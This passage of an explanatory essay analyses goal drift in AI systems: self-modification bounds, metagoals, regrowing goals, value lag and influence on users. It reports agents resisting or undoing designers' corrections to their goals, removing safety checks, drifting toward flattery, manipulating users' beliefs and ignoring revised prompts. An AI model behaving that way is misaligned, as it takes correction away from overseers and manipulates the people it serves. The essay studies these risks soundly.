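The first term comes from discounting. When the agent plans at step 1, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ, so the agent can accept any later loss that discounting shrinks below ε. The second term is the most value the agent can lose. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

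| Step | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.016 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.019 |
| 918 | 10 (everything) | 100 (everything) |

In the worst case at γ = 0.9, an agent behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then hands over to a successor that achieves nothing. Measured from step 1, the handover reduces discounted value by less than 0.01. An agent that could not modify itself, and whose choices were within 0.01 of the best at every step, would never fall more than 0.01 behind. Self-modification does the damage because the first agent's small tolerance lets it create a successor that need not meet the same standard.

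The bound grows by a factor of 1/γ each step. At γ = 0.9, it grows like a deviation with a self-reinforcement rate of 0.11 and no restoring term. More careful planning therefore delays the worst case only briefly. Cutting ε to a tenth of its size at this γ postpones total loss by 22 steps, from step 67 to step 89. A higher γ, which means the agent gives more weight to the future, delays the loss much more, as the last column shows.

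The average loss can also be small when the loss in a rare case is large. Suppose one observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and the agent picks a successor that acts well unless that observation occurs, after which it earns nothing. The loss in that case is 9, but the average loss is 0.009, which is within the tolerance.

The possible loss from errors of knowledge, unlike that from careless choices, does not grow with time. At γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses perfectly can lose 0.2 if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 in every situation, and about 1.65 if its predictions are wrong by up to 0.01. Such an agent keeps doing what is best by its slightly mistaken view and rejects any successor that would do worse by that view, so its original error persists without growing, like the steady offset in the linear equation. At first, faulty predictions can cause a much larger loss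 than careless choices, but from step 50 careless choices can cause the larger loss.

These are worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do this badly. The bounds assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, without outside correction. If the agent let developers restore its original version every 20 steps, and the restored agent again planned to within 0.01 each time, the same formula would limit the loss to 0.074.

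### Values with several parts

Trained agents may not have a single utility function to protect. Alex Turner, who helped develop an account of learning called *shard theory*, describes learned values as many separate influences, each active in the kind of situation that formed it. In a 2022 essay about training an agent to value diamonds, Turner argued that the agent could start guarding its values once it understood that further training might change them. Seth Herd, who wrote *The alignment stability problem*, doubts that this would be enough to keep the values stable, because further learning could change what "diamond" means to the agent without the agent noticing.

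Separate values can also conflict over whether an agent should change. Imagine an agent that weighs speed at 0.7 and caution at 0.3 when it faces a deadline, and reverses those weights when it reviews its work. Permanently removing a safety check would add 1 unit of speed and subtract 1.5 units of caution. Under the deadline, the change scores 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, so the agent makes it. The same change would score −0.75 during a review and −0.25 with equal weights.

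The agent in this example foresees the consequences and judges them by its present values, but those values depend on when the question comes up. It could restore the check at the next review, unless the change had also weakened its caution. If the weights on its values had been fixed first, the theorem by Everitt and colleagues would apply to the combined values, and an agent with equal weights would have refused the change. So Turner's optimism seems more plausible for an agent that reconciles its values before it can rewrite them.

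### Goals that change less each time

A designer could also give the agent an explicit goal about its goals. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, argues against relying on parts of a system that it cannot change, because the adaptable parts will often find a way around them, and because an agent that deals with people could persuade or bribe someone to change them. Instead, the agent itself would pursue a *metagoal*. If G(t) is its goal at time t and d measures the distance between goals, the metagoal asks that

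d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)),

where N is a fixed interval and c is below 1. Each change must be smaller than the previous one by a constant factor.

This limits how far the goal can move. If the first change is 0.1, the changes cannot total more than 0.1/(1−c), which is 0.2 for c = 0.5 and 1 for c = 0.9. This limit requires the factor c to be constant. If the nth change is instead 0.1/n, giving 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on, the changes still shrink, but their total grows without limit.

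But the rule compares each goal with the one before it, so it doesn't treat the original goal differently from any other. With c = 0.9, an agent can follow the rule exactly and still end up ten times as far from its original goal as it was after its first change.

Goertzel then argues that the whole system would behave as a *contraction*, a process that brings any two starting states closer together until both reach the same fixed point. That does not follow from the metagoal. Suppose two agents start with goals 1 apart, and both move by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 in the same direction. Both obey the metagoal, but their goals remain 1 apart.

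A true contraction would not by itself protect the original goal either. If every interval cut the distance between two agents' goals by 10%, agents that began with opposite goals would have almost the same goal after 50 intervals, so at least one would have abandoned the goal it started with. The fixed point also has to be the intended goal, and nothing in the metagoal ensures that.

Goertzel calls the treatment semi-formal, with only roughly sketched proofs, and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For instance, the agent might devote too little effort to the metagoal, or the distance measure might omit something important. Random events would also keep disturbing the goal, and Goertzel expects the changes to settle at a small, steady size. The goal would then follow a random walk, with nothing to bring it back.

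In further versions, the agent may revise the metagoal and even the distance measure, which raises Zittrain's question about who defines "better". If each new measure made every distance 20% shorter than the last one did, constant changes of 0.1 would appear to shrink. Goertzel requires changes to the measure to shrink as well, judged by the older measure, but concedes that the argument then needs more assumptions. Moderated goal evolution, a looser alternative, can cap the change in each interval. Like a trust region, such a cap limits how fast the goals drift but not how far they drift in total.

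### Goals that regrow after damage

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel extends the idea from changes that an agent chooses to changes that happen to it, such as forgetting, damage or tampering. The essay starts with a thought experiment in which someone deletes the sentence that states an agent's goal. Goertzel argues that in most present systems, nothing would bring the goal back. A person's honesty, by contrast, also exists in habits, memories and relationships, and would probably regrow from them. Goertzel says that an agent *possesses* a goal if its ordinary thinking, remembering and self-repair rebuild both the goal and the goal's control over behaviour after a deletion.

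Goertzel uses a measure of how far the agent is from holding its goal securely. The agent possesses the goal if ordinary operation keeps reducing this distance and damage increases it only in proportion to the size of the damage. Because the distance is now measured from the intended goal, this is a restoring term in the strict sense, unlike the 2024 formula. It also works without foresight. *A Matter of Time* (2026) notes that self-maintaining systems in general can compensate for disturbances and return to a stable state without being organised to anticipate anything.

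The agent needs two protections, which Goertzel calls the gate and the weave. The gate checks deliberate modifications before they happen, and the weave is the web of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. Forgetting and corruption wear the goal away at a steady rate if there is no weave, even when the gate is perfect. Without a gate, one approved change that is too large can destroy the goal despite a perfect weave.

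When changes, damage and repair occur together, drift stays bounded as long as repair between changes lowers the dial by more than the next round of disruption raises it. How easily an agent meets this condition depends on how its repair works. In the following example, which is not Goertzel's, each change raises the dial by 0.1. One kind of repair removes 5% of the reading at each step. The other can remove at most 0.004 a step, however high the reading is. The table gives readings just after a change.

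| Steps between changes | Repair of 5% a step | Repair of 0.004 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | settles at 0.44 | rises by 0.08 each round |
| 20 | settles at 0.16 | rises by 0.02 each round |
| 30 | settles at 0.13 | stays at 0.10 |

Proportional repair always limits the drift, though the limit may be too high. Repair on a limited budget has a sharp threshold at 25 steps between changes. With 20 steps, the dial reaches 1 at the 46th change, even though all the changes are the same size. Reviewing each change on its own would not reveal the problem. Goertzel therefore wants the gate to compare disruption with the capacity for repair before every change. The gate might then approve a modification when the goal is healthy but refuse the same one while the agent is still recovering. Under this rule, longer intervals allow larger changes.

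The agents Goertzel has in mind would more realistically have limited resources for repair, because repair competes with other processes for the system's attention. An attacker could weaken a goal indirectly, by keeping the system too busy to repair it. The essay recommends guaranteeing repair a minimum share of resources.

The plan is to build this into OmegaClaw. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes OmegaClaw as an agent written in a language designed for self-modification, with a store of symbolic knowledge as its memory. Each important value would have its own region of that memory, with rules for repairing it. For example, if the statement of a value disappeared but the memories behind it survived, the agent would derive the statement again. Developers could run the rules in different orders to check whether they rebuild the same value each time. If they don't, the agent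 never had one definite value.

To test the theory, an experimenter would copy the agent into an isolated environment, delete a goal's statement, its supporting memories or its links to action, and plot recovery time against the amount of damage. The resulting curve should then predict recovery from kinds of damage left out of those trials. Goertzel sets out theorems and proofs in a separate technical paper, but when the essay appeared in July 2026, nobody had yet run the experiments to measure how much damage a goal in OmegaClaw could survive.

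Those experiments would also need to examine the agent's memories. Suppose an agent has drifted towards flattery for a month and has stored conversations in which flattery worked. If someone then deletes its rule about honesty, the repair process may use those conversations to rebuild a weaker rule. The dial would read zero if its definition of a healthy goal came from the same memories.

### Agents that already edit themselves

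Current agents rarely rewrite a utility function, but many change the memories, tools and instructions that guide them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined after self-training and after agents accumulated memories. It also found security flaws in tools that agents had made and reused.

Suppose a customer-service agent saves its best-rated conversations and imitates them. At first, 10% of its conversations include a refund, and these are twice as likely to be saved as the others. If the agent then gives refunds as often as they appear in the saved conversations, the odds of a refund double each round, and after five rounds 78% of conversations include one. The agent never decided to value refunds. It resembles the ignorant agent because it changes what will guide its later choices without predicting the effect. Training on a majority vote is closer to the hedonistic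 case because the changed model sets the standard for scoring its own answers, though it does not plan this.

*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, November 2026) reports a more direct test, in which AI models could edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it. Naam calls the experiment surprisingly positive.

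The agreement suggests a consistent push, like the bias b, rather than random wandering. The push may come from values the models had already learned in training, in which case the edits brought the documents closer to those values. Whether the third change counts as drift depends on the anchor, because the change moves away from a company's instructions but perhaps towards what the public would choose. An edited document is also only a statement of principles, so finding out whether the new rules had any effect would require observing the models' later behaviour. A good first edit doesn't guarantee that later edits will be good. If each revised document guides the next revision, the size and direction of successive edits would show whether the principles were settling or still moving.

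*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes separate loops for keeping a goal and revising it. The inner loop holds an agent to its task by repeating the original specification, keeping an explicit record of current goals, and triggering a new plan when the agent approaches the edge of the task. If the agent keeps violating the specification despite these corrections, the outer loop starts to revise the goal, on the assumption that the task has changed or the goal was badly expressed. But an agent whose self-reinforcement outweighs its inner loop would also keep violating its specification, and the outer loop might then rewrite the goal to fit the drift. The decision to revise therefore needs evidence from outside the agent, such as confirmation from the person who set the task.

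### Protecting the wrong goal

Foresight and regrowth both preserve an agent's existing goal, whether or not its designers intended that goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist if its designers specify its utility function badly and later try to correct it. Suppose that, measured by its present goal, the agent expects to score 8 if it keeps the goal and 3 if the designers replace it. It would give up as many as 5 points to prevent the correction. By the same reasoning, an agent designed to keep learning what people value may rewrite itself to stop learning, because learning would change its present goal.

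An agent that regrows its goals might undo a correction without planning to. A reader of Goertzel's essay objects that the dial measures movement away from the current goal, but not whether that movement is damage or a justified revision. If developers moved a goal by 0.5 and the agent repaired 5% of the remaining difference at each step, half the correction would be gone after 14 steps and 90% after 45. To make the correction last, the developers would also have to change the memories and repair rules from which the old goal regrows.

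The order of events therefore matters. If an agent's goal drifts during training and the agent only later becomes able to foresee and prevent such changes, it will defend the drifted goal as well as it would have defended the original.

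## Anchors that are wrong or out of date

A restoring term can hold a system exactly at its anchor and the result can still be bad, because the anchor may be wrong. A specification may contain a mistake from the start, or it may have been right when people wrote it and become wrong since. For example, slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and a system held to the standards of that time would still defend it today.

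### How far an objective falls behind

Suppose the right standard moves at a steady speed v, and let e be the distance by which the objective trails it. If the anchor moves with the standard, the restoring term keeps closing the gap while the standard keeps reopening it:

de/dt = v − (k−a)e.

The gap settles at v/(k−a), which is 0.2 when v = 0.01 and k−a = 0.05. This is the steady offset from the linear equation, with v, the speed of the standard, replacing the bias b, so a stronger pull reduces it.

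If the anchor stays where it was, a well-controlled objective stays there too, and the gap grows as vt. At v = 0.01 per step, it reaches 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000. The gap does not depend on the strength k, so a stronger pull does not reduce it.

Most anchors fall somewhere in between, because developers update them from time to time. If they move the anchor to the current standard every 50 steps, then on average the anchor is out of date by 0.25 and the objective trails the standard by 0.45. A stronger pull can remove at most 0.2 of that gap, and the remaining 0.25 depends on how often the developers update the anchor.

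### Assistants that learn old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what such a lag could do to a whole society. In this Google DeepMind study, published in July, everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a model of its user's values. Leaving out the influence of friends and neighbours, the equations for one user are

dV/dt = α(M−V) + w(E−V) and dM/dt = λ(V−M).

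V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that best suit current social conditions. People learn from society at rate w, and the assistant updates its model at rate λ. The parameter α, called the alignment strength, measures how strongly the assistant's behaviour draws the user towards its model, so it is closer to influence than to accuracy.

If E moves at speed v, the user eventually trails it by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). The table applies the equations to the study's default values of w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step.

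| Assistant's pull, α | Assistant's learning rate, λ | Distance the user trails | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 27 |

An assistant that updates quickly does much less to hold its user back, because its model is never far from the user's present values.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with values in 60 dimensions. After a sudden shift of 0.8 in the norms, recovery took longer at higher α, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a shorter run with a shift of 1.5, the population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 was still far from the new norms when the run ended 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but it is better described as recovering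 very slowly. They prove that every such displacement in their model eventually dies out, and by the equations above a little over a third of the gap would remain after 120 steps.

Users in the model have little reason to notice the problem. They stop using an assistant when its model differs from their own values, and under steady drift that difference settles at v/λ, regardless of α. At the default settings, they would keep using the assistant more than 99% of the time even if its model and their values had both fallen far behind.

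The study assumes that society is moving in the right direction, and it acknowledges this as a limitation. If the new norms eroded human rights, the delay an assistant causes would be a benefit. The equations describe how much an assistant slows change, but people still have to judge whether the change is good.

The researchers suggest lowering α and raising λ whenever the user falls behind. In their simulation, lowering α alone was not enough, because the assistant's model stayed near the old norms and pulled the user back once α rose again. Both adjustments also require measuring the distance from E, so a real assistant would need some way to estimate the right standard.

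### When the system changes the people who judge it

Social norms partly consist of the values people hold, so an assistant that slows change in its users' values can also slow change in the norms. Tomašev and colleagues add this loop by letting E move towards the average user. If E does so at the same rate as people learn from society, and λ is 0.1, the norms move at half the speed of outside change when there are no assistants, at a third of it when α = 0.1, and at a seventh of it when α = 0.5.

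A system can also change people's values in a direction of its own. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can reward such influence. In its main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

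Over three steps, Bob's ratings total 30 if the system leaves him alone and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if it influences him. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans over three or more steps, even though he objects at the start. Planning over a shorter period removes this incentive but can create others. Misleading headlines, for example, may attract readers immediately and only later make them distrust the website.

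Using only Bob's initial ratings protects him if developers collect them before anything has influenced him. If they collect them afterwards, the best policy under those ratings is to keep him influenced, and to influence him again if he recovers. Collecting new ratings may not help, because by then Bob is asking for more of what influenced him.

### How a fresh anchor can reinforce drift

The following calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how this affects a restoring term. Suppose each unit of deviation in the system moves the people who supply its anchor by g units in the same direction, and developers keep updating the anchor to match them. A system at distance x from the original anchor is then (1−g)x from the updated one. The restoring term becomes −k(1−g)x, and the deviation grows at rate a − k(1−g). The table uses a = 0.10.

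| Influence on people, g | Result with k = 0.15 | Result with k = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies out | dies out |
| 0.5 | doubles about every 28 steps | dies out |
| 1 | doubles about every 7 steps | doubles about every 7 steps |
| 1.2 | doubles about every 5 steps | doubles about every 3.5 steps |

At g = 1, people's views follow the system exactly, so surveys of its users would find no disagreement with it, and the restoring term has no effect. When g is above 1, the anchor moves ahead of the system and pulls the system after it, so a stronger pull makes the drift faster. This could happen if a recommender's slightly sensational clips made viewers want much more sensational ones.

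Developers can reduce g by collecting judgements from people who have not used the system, though this gets harder as more people use it and influence one another. The essay *reward function learning the value function* describes the ideal learning process as "uninfluenceable". In its example, a domestic robot has not yet learned whether its task is cooking or washing. Ideally, the robot's actions could help it find out which task it has but could not change the task. The essay argues that a weaker property, "unriggable", provides many of the same benefits.

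### Fixed values, limited change and reflection

A fixed standard protects against manipulation and harmful shifts in public opinion, and it is easy to check whether a system meets it. The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* considers a fixed standard the more likely result of training, since a model learns what people want at the time of training, but it still prefers a system that follows what people currently want.

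Even a fixed standard can change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant faithful to that ambition encourages him to become one, but he then hates the life. A single standard for everyone can also make people more alike. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues give every assistant a pull towards values chosen by its developer. Suppose two groups are best suited to values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at zero. If the resulting pull on users is as strong as their own learning, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

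In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) would let people's values change but limit the system's influence on that change. They argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, so a system that regularly interacts with people cannot avoid affecting what they want. They propose five constraints. A system should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against their deeper values, leaving them with regrets, shifting their preferences too far or too fast, or adding to the factual errors behind those preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

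To limit influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences with those the person would have had under a baseline, such as no intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The distance between the two must stay below a limit at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. They describe the per-step limit as a limit on speed, but their formula caps the distance itself. A lasting shift also keeps using up the budget after the preferences have stopped changing. With a budget of 5, a shift of 0.1 uses it up in 50 steps, even if the person is happy with the result. To allow gradual, lasting change, developers would have to limit the change from one step to the next instead. That limit alone would let small shifts add up indefinitely, as with moderated goal evolution in self-modifying agents.

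Others put more weight on reflection. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people's values in ways they could not have foreseen. An assistant anchored to a person's present values might steer them away from such experiences. Kanwal and Tran's constraint on regret tests whether people would endorse what happened to them, judged by the preferences they hold at the end. But Bob, once influenced, would endorse having become a conspiracy theorist. Reflection is a better test when the system has not shaped it, for example when people have had time away from the system and have heard opposing arguments.

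### Which changes count as improvement

People often have good reasons to call a change in values an improvement. Schools teach tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. A system that never relied on such judgements could do very little. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule under which a system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. The rule protects Bob, but in many settings it permits only inaction. They compare eight possible objectives, including this one, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

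The ratings may not contain the information needed to judge a change. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges. Her ratings, and the way they change, are numerically identical to Bob's, so no rule that uses only those numbers can allow nudging Diana but forbid influencing Bob.

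Facts about the world can sometimes separate such cases. Kanwal and Tran's constraint on factual errors would count against Bob's new beliefs if they were false, and need not count against Diana's exercise. But they deliberately exclude moral disagreements from the constraint, and acknowledge that deciding which changes are improvements requires further value judgements. If a system that had drifted made those judgements, it would tend to approve changes towards its drifted values. It can still offer evidence and arguments, but the decision needs a standard from outside the system.

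### Who may authorise a revision

Even one person can give conflicting instructions. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Both instructions come from Alice, so checking her identity does not settle which one should count. A procedure agreed in advance could settle it, such as a one-day wait before she can cancel the original request.

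For AI systems generally, Li and colleagues assign this authority to a *principal*, the person or institution entitled to set the goal, possibly on behalf of others. An AI system may analyse options and give advice. Clarifying an existing goal only adds information, but changing it requires the principal's authority. They cite a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer they could apply for a reduced fare after flying. The airline tried to hold the chatbot responsible, but a tribunal rejected this. Li and colleagues leave it to society to decide whether a principal's standard is legitimate.

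A genuine revision should leave a record of an authenticated decision that stated the new standard before the behaviour changed. With drift, the behaviour changes first, and managers may then approve it because the system already works that way. Developers can similarly turn drift into the new reference by copying a drifted model.

The people who approve a revision also need evidence that does not come from the system, enough time to consider it, and the power to refuse. Human approval does not guarantee a sound decision. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. For an important revision, the proposers could also ask people who have not used the system to judge it, and adopt it for a trial period while keeping the old standard for comparison.

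An authorised revision may still fail to take effect. In the simulated trading experiments, some models kept pursuing their old goal after the system prompt had changed. Developers therefore have to update every restoring term along with the written goal.
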